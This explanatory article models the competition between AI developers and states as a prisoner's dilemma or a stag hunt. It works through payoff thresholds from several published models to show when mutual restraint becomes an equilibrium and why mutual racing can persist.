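# Stag hunt dynamics in AI development: when mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium and mutual racing remains one

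## Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt: the games and the terms

In game theory, a stag hunt is a situation in which two parties do best by cooperating, but neither wants to cooperate unless the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some researchers think competition to build advanced AI is a stag hunt, while others think it is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, an agreement to slow down can hold without an enforcer, provided each side trusts the other to keep it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the agreement even when it is sure the other will comply.

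The games have two players, AI developers that may be companies or states. Each chooses between racing, which means developing AI capabilities at full speed, and restraint. Restraint covers both pausing (stopping the growth of capabilities) and pacing (letting capabilities advance no faster than the work on making them safe). Published models differ in which kind they use. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states a choice between racing and a complete pause. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, has two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

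The two choices combine in four ways, so each developer faces four possible payoffs:

- R, the reward, is what it gets if both hold back.
- T, the temptation, is what it gets by racing against a restrained rival.
- P, the punishment, is what it gets if both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets by holding back while its rival races.

A payoff includes everything the developer cares about, including its share of the harm from any disaster. How the developer ranks the four outcomes determines which game it is in.

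### Swapping R and T

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign payoffs to the race as its advocates see it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The players are mainly powerful states, and the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, and the comparison here uses only the order. Swapping the top two payoffs, so that R = 4 and T = 3, turns the game into a stag hunt. The table lists the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

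| First developer | Second developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Restraint | Racing | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Racing | Restraint | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Racing | Racing | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. When each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, the outcome is an equilibrium, often called a Nash equilibrium. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that it is stable because neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. To find the equilibria of a small game, one can check in each cell of the payoff table whether either player would gain by switching.

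In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. If only one holds back, that developer can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by racing too, so this outcome is not an equilibrium either. If both race, a developer that stops on its own drops from 2 to 0. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both developers would prefer the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint.

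In the stag hunt, a developer has no reason to abandon mutual restraint, because doing so would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. When only one developer races, the restrained one would gain by racing too (0 to 2) and the racing one would gain by holding back (3 to 4), so this outcome is not an equilibrium. Mutual racing is stable for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma, since a developer that stops alone still drops from 2 to 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing.

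*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between AI language models, also lists a third, "mixed" equilibrium of the stag hunt, in which both players choose randomly between their options. With the numbers in the table, each developer would hold back with probability two thirds. Its rival would then earn an average of 2/3 × 4 ≈ 2.67 from restraint and 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 ≈ 2.67 from racing, so it would have no reason to favor either. A company seems unlikely to set its strategy this way, but the two-thirds figure is a useful break-even point, because a developer more confident than that in its rival's restraint does better by holding back.

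John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the two standard ways of comparing equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the example, mutual restraint is payoff-dominant because it gives each player 4, while mutual racing gives each 2. Risk dominance concerns how safe a choice is for a player who cannot tell what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to choose either option. Restraint earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average and racing earns (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so mutual racing is risk-dominant.

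The two standards need not conflict. If the payoff for falling behind were S = 1.5 instead of 0, restraint would earn 2.75 against the same rival and meet both standards. Theories differ on which equilibrium real players reach when the standards conflict.

### From Rousseau's hunters to arms races

The stag hunt takes its name from a few lines about early humans in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). To take a deer, each hunter had to stay at his post, but if a hare came within reach, he went after it and cared little that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau explained that such people hardly thought about the next day. In the modern game, by contrast, the hunter thinks ahead and would rather have a share of the stag. He goes for the hare only because he doubts that the others will stay at their posts.

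Rousseau gave no values for the two animals, but Skyrms (2001) supplied some in *The Stag Hunt*. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag together is worth 4 each, and hunting stag alone is worth nothing, so T and P in the notation above are both 3. Skyrms also counted a game as a stag hunt if a lone hare hunter does a little better because nobody competes for the hares, which makes T larger than P. Some writers call this version an assurance game, after a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen. It is the natural version for AI, where racing should be worth more against a restrained rival than against one that is also racing.

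By then, the political scientist Robert Jervis had applied the stag hunt to arms races in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), matching each outcome of the hunt to an outcome among states. Trapping the stag together corresponds to mutual disarmament, which is every state's first choice. The second choice is to be armed while others are disarmed, the third is an arms competition with a high risk of war, and the last is to be disarmed while others are armed. Even when hunters share a first choice, one may have reason to doubt his companions, because any of them might misunderstand the situation, lack self-control when a rabbit runs past, or distrust someone else in the group.

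Jervis compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and observed that the prisoner's dilemma contains offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect. In the payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that switches from restraint to racing gains 1 if its rival is restrained (the offensive incentive) and 2 if its rival is racing (the defensive incentive). In the stag hunt, the same switch loses 1 if the rival is restrained but still gains 2 if the rival is racing, so the only motive for racing is fear that the rival will race.

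Jervis then listed changes that make mutual cooperation more likely in a stag hunt or an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma: raising R or S, lowering T or P, or strengthening each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, strengthening that expectation has no effect, because racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

A footnote in the same article gives an example of an analyst missing the distinction. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for the British government on whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He considered what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded in favor of building. He left out the case in which neither built, and Jervis remarked that this strongly biased the analysis. The payoff in that case is R, and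 without it an analyst cannot tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, because T > P > S is possible in both.

The same weapons can produce either game, depending on the decision being made. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Suppose building costs 1 and lets a sole builder take 2 from the other side. Then T = 1, R = 0, P = −1 and S = −2, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose both sides have the weapons and either can retaliate after an attack, though less effectively than if it had struck first. The essay's payoffs for striking or refraining are R = 0, T = −2, P = −4 and S = −5. This is a stag hunt, because the certainty of retaliation pushes T below R.

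Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms took a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and supposed that after each round there is a 60 percent chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Two conditional cooperators earn 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each on average. A constant defector who meets one of them earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 7 in total, while the conditional cooperator earns 4. Two constant defectors earn 5 each. So R = 7.5, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 4, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt. If the chance of another round falls below one half, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

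Skyrms concluded from this that the prospect of future dealings changes the form of the cooperation problem without solving it, since a player who expects others to defect will still defect. He saw the social contract the same way. Life without the contract must be an equilibrium, or there would be nothing to escape from, and life under it must also be an equilibrium, or it would not last. Skyrms (2003) developed the idea at book length in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*.

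It is less clear how far repetition helps with AI. Repetition helps only if there are later rounds in which to punish a defector, and a developer that won a decisive lead might not face any. The basic model by Abraham and colleagues has a single round, in which exactly one country develops AGI.

### Chicken, deadlock and harmony

Chicken is another candidate, alongside the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios built on classic games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. These pairings are modeling choices, not derived from measured payoffs, but they show that "the AI race" may be several games at once. Two payoff comparisons mostly distinguish the games. Comparing R with T determines the best reply to restraint, and comparing P with S determines the best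 reply to racing.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria without chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Racing | Racing | Both race |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Racing | Racing | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Restraint | Racing | Both hold back; both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Racing | Restraint | One races, the other holds back |
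| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Restraint | Restraint | Both hold back |

In chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Each most wants the other to swerve but would rather give way than collide. An AI race would be a game of chicken if uncontested victory were the best outcome for each developer and a race between two reckless developers were worse for each than losing. In a stag hunt, a developer that convinces its rival it will hold back gives the rival a reason to hold back too, but in chicken the same assurance gives the rival a reason to race. A developer in chicken therefore gains by seeming unable to stop.

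In both deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the two games are easy to confuse. In deadlock, though, both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have no better outcome to agree on. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, deadlock can occur when the danger is very low and the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

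A game can also be a deadlock in a single round but a dilemma over the whole race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses single-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock because joint restraint gives each player less than joint racing. Over the whole race, though, unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always choose safety can expect to earn 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Joint restraint is therefore better for both once the risk exceeds about 13 percent.

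### The border between the games

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to advocates of racing. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates allow, and that the first state to build AGI may be unable to dominate the rest. Their revised payoffs are R = 3, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, since neither side gains by leaving it, but it is fragile. Racing gives a state the same payoff as restraint if its rival holds back and 1 more if its rival races, so even slight doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice.

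Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence reply that a state which stops while its rival continues falls behind, so racing is the better choice in every case. Roussel and colleagues set out to test this argument. Its premise establishes only that P exceeds S, which is also true in the stag hunt. For racing to be better in every case, T must also exceed R, so that a state gains by racing even when its rival has stopped.

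## How a rising shared risk turns the dilemma into a stag hunt

A state that races against a restrained rival is more likely to win, but it also makes a catastrophe more likely. If the catastrophe would do little harm compared with the value of the prize, T exceeds R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With enough harm, R exceeds T. Roussel and colleagues calculated two thresholds for a race between two states to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every economically relevant field. Between the thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, because each state's best reply is to show restraint if the other does and to race if the other races. Above the upper threshold, restraint is the best reply even to racing.

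### The two thresholds

In the model, exactly one state wins the race. A winner that paused to make its system safe causes no catastrophe, while a winner that raced causes one with a probability of 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues based this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of the field saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. The model has four other quantities:

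- Δ, the capability gap, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research progress and wealth. At parity it is 0.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- C, the cost of uncontrolled AI, is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, measured against the value of a safe win.
- σ, the uncertainty, determines how closely the result follows capability. When σ is small, a small lead almost decides the race.

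If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard wins with probability 1 − q. This is a contest function, a rule that converts relative strength into a chance of winning. Racing against a paused rival has the same effect as 0.15 of extra capability. At parity with σ = 0.1, a state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent and leaves the paused state with 18 percent.

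A state's expected payoff is then

(chance it wins) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance its rival wins) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own level of safety and s′ is its rival's. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The cost C appears in both brackets because a catastrophe harms both states, whoever causes it.

Setting T equal to R and solving for C gives the lower threshold. Setting P equal to S gives the upper one. For a state that wins with probability q when both make the same choice, and with B = 0.15/σ, the results are:

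Lower threshold: C = (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − q) − 1

Upper threshold: C = (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − q) − 1

If two equal states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1, then q = 0.5 and B = 1.5. The lower threshold is 6.6667 × 0.7769 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59, and the upper threshold is 5.6667 × 3.4817 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.86. With W = 1 a safe loss is worth zero, so at the lower threshold the gap between a safe loss and a catastrophe is 1.59 times the gap between victory and a safe loss.

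The payoffs in the next table and the other worked figures for this model are calculated from the paper's formulas. Roussel and colleagues did not report them.

| C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

At C = 1, racing against a paused rival is worth 0.57, more than the 0.50 from mutual restraint. At C = 4 it is worth only 0.20, so a state no longer gains by exploiting its rival's restraint. But it would still race against a racing rival, because −0.18 is better than −0.31. At C = 10 a state does better to pause even if its rival races, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

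The thresholds are far apart because a state's own restraint reduces the danger much less when its rival is racing. The chance of catastrophe is zero if neither state races, 12.3 percent if one does and 15 percent if both do. Switching from racing to restraint therefore cuts that chance by 12.3 percentage points if the rival is restrained, but by only 2.7 points if the rival is racing. Against a racing rival, C has to be much larger before restraint is worth the lost chance of victory.

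R stays at 0.50 throughout, on the generous assumption that two states that pause still get ASI eventually, each has an even chance of winning, and neither loses anything from the delay. If a long pause meant giving up medical or economic benefits for years, R would be smaller and the lower threshold higher.

### What moves the thresholds

| Conditions | Stag hunt begins at C = | Stag hunt ends at C = |
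|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Parity, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Gap of 0.05, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.22 | 6.45 |
| Gap of 0.1, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | No stag hunt | No stag hunt |

A smaller winner's advantage (W) lowers both thresholds, because a state loses less if it is beaten in a race that ends without catastrophe. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, a catastrophe need only be about half as bad as before for restraint to become an equilibrium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest, which is an argument for a lower W.

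Greater uncertainty also lowers both thresholds. When σ doubles to 0.2, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning to 68 percent instead of 82, so cutting corners helps less. Using a different model of states, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) similarly found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when small leads produce large differences in the chance of victory. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and when ASI can be built. But in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it, and σ seems better understood as how much luck affects who wins.

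The results also depend on the 15 percent figure, which sets both the danger of racing and the speed that racing adds. At parity with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 2.93 and 5.16 if the figure is 5 percent, and 0.58 and 21.3 if it is 30 percent. The existence of a stag hunt between two thresholds is therefore a more robust result than any particular value of C. What states and companies believe C to be is a separate question.

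A capability gap gives the two states different thresholds. The leader is likely to win anyway, so it has less reason to take risks, while the laggard has more. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if C is above the laggard's lower threshold, and mutual racing is one only if C is below the leader's upper threshold. As the gap widens, the laggard's lower threshold rises and the leader's upper threshold falls, until they meet at a gap of about 0.13. Beyond that gap, there is no stag hunt at any C.

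With a gap of 0.2, for instance, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C passes 1.35, but the laggard does so only once C passes 3.56. At C = 2, if both pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.12. Racing alone raises its chance of winning to 38 percent and its expected payoff to 0.21, even after accounting for the added risk of catastrophe. The leader still prefers to pause, because its expected payoff is 0.51 from pausing and 0.45 from racing. If only the laggard races, the chance of catastrophe is 5.7 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

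Roussel and colleagues call this situation the "Subversion" world, one of four in the paper. In the "Preemption" world both states race, in the "Trust" world mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and in the "Safe Harmony" world both states hold back. Not every case of Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma. With a gap of 0.05 and C = 1.5, the leader would hold back if the laggard did, but the laggard races regardless, so the leader races in self-defense. Reassuring the leader would not help, because the laggard will race anyway.

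### Models in which competition only erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analyzed a similar race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) without finding a stag hunt. In their model, each team of AI developers has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

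The equilibrium is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If the capabilities of n teams are spread evenly between 0 and μ, each team chooses a safety level s = μ/(en), where e is enmity, or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. In this example, knowledge of capabilities raises the two-team risk at full enmity from 50 to 67 percent.

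This model has no equivalent of a rising C. A disaster is worth 0 and enmity cannot exceed 1, so a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. In the notation of Roussel and colleagues, C is fixed at 0 and e equals W. Their formulas also predict a race at C = 0 when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

The result also depends on whether teams choose between two options or from a continuous range. With only two options, the same formulas give a stag hunt at C = 0 if W is between about 0.10 and 0.39. Armstrong and colleagues let each team reduce its precautions by small amounts, and their formula gives a single symmetric equilibrium at the point where a little more speed is no longer worth the added risk. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speeds continuously over time and found conditions in which racing and pacing are both equilibria.

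More recently, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) modeled firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI below a critical market size, but above it they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

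In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explained why a firm would pursue something it expects to be harmful: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize but is still exposed to the catastrophe. According to the article, if one company could convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which could leave all the companies better off. Firms in this model therefore respond to each other's caution, even when the danger alone doesn't stop them.

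### When more danger does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, took the argument further and concluded that no catastrophe, however large, would deter states from racing to AGI. In this model the first state to deploy AGI, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V. Otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

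Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so a state prefers leading to following whenever V is greater than I/π, whatever the value of D. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values of V the "suicide region", because a state in that range deploys even though its expected payoff is negative.

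For example, let I = 1 and π = 0.5. If D = 10, the suicide region runs from V = 2 to V = 12. At V = 5, the leader's expected payoff is −3.5 and the follower's is −5. If D rises to 100, the region runs from 2 to 102, and the payoffs at V = 5 fall to −48.5 and −50. Both states are worse off, but their decision doesn't change because leading is still better by 1.5.

This differs from the threshold result because the two models compare different outcomes. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys, which is worth 0 to each. Tan defends the omission by arguing that the race is already under way, so a state should treat its rival's acceleration as the default. In Tan's reading, the threshold model of Abraham and colleagues describes the time before the race begins, when countries can still choose whether to cooperate.

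Adding the missing outcome to Tan's payoffs restores the threshold. If V and D stay at 5 and 10, and each state is equally likely to be first when both try to deploy, the payoffs are R = 0, T = −3.5, P = −4.25 and S = −5, which make the game a stag hunt. Lowering D to 2 gives T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −0.25 and S = −1, which make it a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at D = 3, where the expected payoff from leading falls to zero. The suicide region is therefore the stag hunt as seen by a state that is certain its rival will deploy.

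Tan's discussion of monitoring supports the same conclusion. If a state can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it again weighs the full harm of a catastrophe and can put safety first. That harm was always part of its payoffs, and it stopped affecting the state's choice only because the state believed its rival was about to deploy. The suicide-region result gives good reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe will stop a race once both sides are sure the other will continue. It does not show that mutual restraint would break down if each side expected it, though how confident a state must be in its rival is a separate question.

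Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs directly. The first is a liability that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system. This liability would not cancel out, but it would have to reach 2D to make the leader bear the full loss to both states. The second is to share the prize. In the example with D = 10, guaranteeing the follower about 45 percent of V would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states combined. This agrees with the effect of a lower W in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

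### Whose restraint reduces the danger

The models also disagree about whether one's own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely when a rival is certain to race. In Tan's basic model it makes no difference, because the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. In Roussel and colleagues' model it lowers the chance slightly, because a paused state sometimes wins and its AI is safe. Their model has an upper threshold only because of this small effect.

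The model of Abraham and colleagues has a lower threshold of shared risk, above which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but no upper threshold above which mutual acceleration stops being one. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates while the other keeps to the baseline pace, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. Both countries lose c if either accelerates. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers it by c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt at c = 2.4. If its rival accelerates, a country loses c either way, so it always does better by accelerating too.

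In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer isolated this assumption in a model with only one parameter. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both.

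If the risks from two projects add up, each player's own project lowers its payoff by r whatever the other does, so starting is better when r is below 1 and holding back is better when r is above 1. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.75, and at r = 1.5 restraint is better against either move. There is no stag hunt in between, because the lower and upper thresholds are both 1.

At the other extreme, a second project might add no risk, because either every such process would end in disaster or none would. At r = 1.5, a player then gets −0.5 from starting, whether or not the other starts, −1.5 from holding back while the other starts, and 0 if both hold back. This is a stag hunt, and it remains one however large r becomes. Conitzer compared it to two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one does, the other gains no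 safety by going without.

Conitzer thought the truth was probably somewhere between these extremes. The stag hunt lasts from r = 1 to r = 2 if a second project adds half as much risk as the first, and from r = 1 to r = 10 if it adds a tenth as much. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if the loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe, restraint protects a player even when the rival races, and mutual restraint can become the only equilibrium when the danger is high.

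| Model | Does restraint reduce the danger if the rival races? | What happens as the danger grows |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues, at parity | Slightly | Prisoner's dilemma, then stag hunt, then harmony |
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Prisoner's dilemma, then stag hunt |
| Conitzer, risks add up | Yes, as much as if the rival holds back | Deadlock, then prisoner's dilemma, then harmony |
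| Conitzer, risks do not add up | No | Deadlock, then stag hunt |
| Tan, equal safety | No | Both race, because each takes the other's racing as given |

Restraint could also increase the danger if a developer is right to think that its rival is more careless. Tan calls the resulting motive to deploy first the "saviour premium". In the earlier example with D = 10, suppose a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4. Deploying first then reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 1, and the value of V at which it prefers to lead falls from 2 to 0. A larger D strengthens this motive. If both sides think they are safer, a greater shared danger can push both toward racing, although at least one of them is mistaken.

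### The second route: repeated play

Repeating the game can create a stag hunt without any increase in danger, as the example from Skyrms showed. The conditional cooperators in that example followed a grim trigger strategy, in which a player races forever after a single betrayal. The payoffs determine how much players must value the future for this threat to work.

Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. Mutual restraint is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player that betrays a grim-trigger rival gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint is at least as good if

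3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is the gain from one betrayal divided by the difference between the betrayer's payoff and the payoff from mutual racing.

When δ is above 0.5, the totals form a stag hunt, as they did for Skyrms. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, which also makes the threat credible, because a player punishing its rival does best by continuing to race.

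The weight δ combines patience with the chance that there will be another round. Suppose a developer values the next round at 95 percent of the present one, but there is a 40 percent chance that someone wins the race for good before it begins. Then δ is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the threat is enough to sustain restraint. If the chance of a final victory rises to 50 percent, δ falls to 0.475 and the threat is no longer enough. Restraint also fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. Developers have no reason to hold back in that round, so they have nothing to lose by racing in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

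The threat works only if players notice a betrayal. With the same payoffs, if detection takes two rounds, the betrayer collects 5 twice, and δ has to be at least 0.71 to sustain restraint. Abraham and colleagues argue that countries therefore need ways to verify each other's conduct before punishment can deter anyone.

Their report also combines the two routes. In its repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the contest over who is first. Suppose the countries earn nothing before AGI arrives and use the grim trigger. A country that betrays the agreement gains its advantage only if AGI arrives in that round, because its rival accelerates from the next round on. But both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives, so the betrayer is certain to bear the shared cost c.

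With the earlier numbers, the one-shot game required c to be above 2.4. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the repeated game requires only a tenth of that, or 0.24. If the chance is 90 percent, the requirement is 2.16, almost as high as in the one-shot game. Repetition therefore helps most while AGI still seems many rounds away.

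## Why mutual racing stays stable when mutual restraint pays more

In a stag hunt, two developers can both prefer mutual restraint, each know that the other prefers it, and still race, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Roussel and colleagues point out that a game's equilibria show which outcomes are stable, but not which one the players will reach. That depends on how likely each developer thinks its rival is to hold back, and on how likely this must be for restraint to be worth the risk.

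### Required confidence

Suppose a developer believes that its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoffs are:

Restraint: pR + (1 − p)S

Racing: pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the required confidence, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which one's own restraint is the better choice:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

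Each bracket is the payoff a developer loses by guessing wrong about its rival. A developer that races against a restrained rival loses R − T compared with holding back, and one that holds back against a racing rival loses P − S compared with racing. In the simple stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, these losses are 1 and 2, so p* is two thirds, the same break-even point as before. If R equals T, p* is 1, and a developer is justified in holding back only if it is certain its rival will too.

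The next table applies the formula to two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. C is again the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

| C | Loss from racing against restraint (R − T) | Loss from restraint against racing (P − S) | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 2.92 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
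| 4 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 8.86 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when the danger, C, reaches 1.59, but it becomes risk-dominant, meaning the better choice against a rival equally likely to race or hold back, only at C = 2.92. At C = 2, a state that holds back gains 0.05 compared with racing if its rival also holds back and loses 0.19 if its rival races. It therefore benefits from holding back only if its rival is almost four times as likely to hold back as to race. By C = 4, holding back can be the better choice even if the state thinks its rival will probably race.

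A small capability gap means the two states need different levels of confidence. With a gap of 0.05 and C = 4, the leader needs only 0.20, while the laggard, which has more reason to take risks, needs 0.40.

In some models, a developer cannot reduce the danger by holding back once a rival races. The confidence it needs in the rival's restraint, p*, then falls as the danger grows but never reaches zero. In Conitzer's model, when a second project adds no risk, p* is 1/r, where r is the expected damage divided by the benefit of going ahead. The stag hunt begins at r = 1, and restraint becomes risk-dominant at r = 2. The model of Abraham and colleagues follows the same pattern: restraint becomes risk-dominant at twice the shared cost that first makes it an equilibrium.

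The formula also provides a numerical test of Tan's claim that no catastrophe is large enough to deter a state from deploying AGI. With the missing outcome restored to Tan's example, the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back is 0.18 when the loss from catastrophe is 10, and 0.015 when it is 100. In the second case, a state would deploy only if it were more than 98 percent sure that its rival would, so even a little doubt would be enough to deter it.

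### A tipping point for beliefs

A developer races when its confidence that the other will hold back is below the required confidence, and holds back when it is above. Suppose that at C = 2, where the required confidence is 79 percent, each of two developers thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other will hold back. Both race. Each then sees the other racing, becomes less confident, and has a stronger reason to race next time. If both had started at 85 percent, with the same technology and payoffs, they would have held back, and each would have seen evidence that its trust was justified.

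Greater danger can move the first pair from racing to restraint, because it lowers the tipping point. At C = 4, their original 70 percent confidence is more than twice what they need. But if they have already raced for several rounds and their confidence has fallen to 20 percent, they keep racing even at C = 4. The same evidence about danger may therefore change behavior early in a race but not later.

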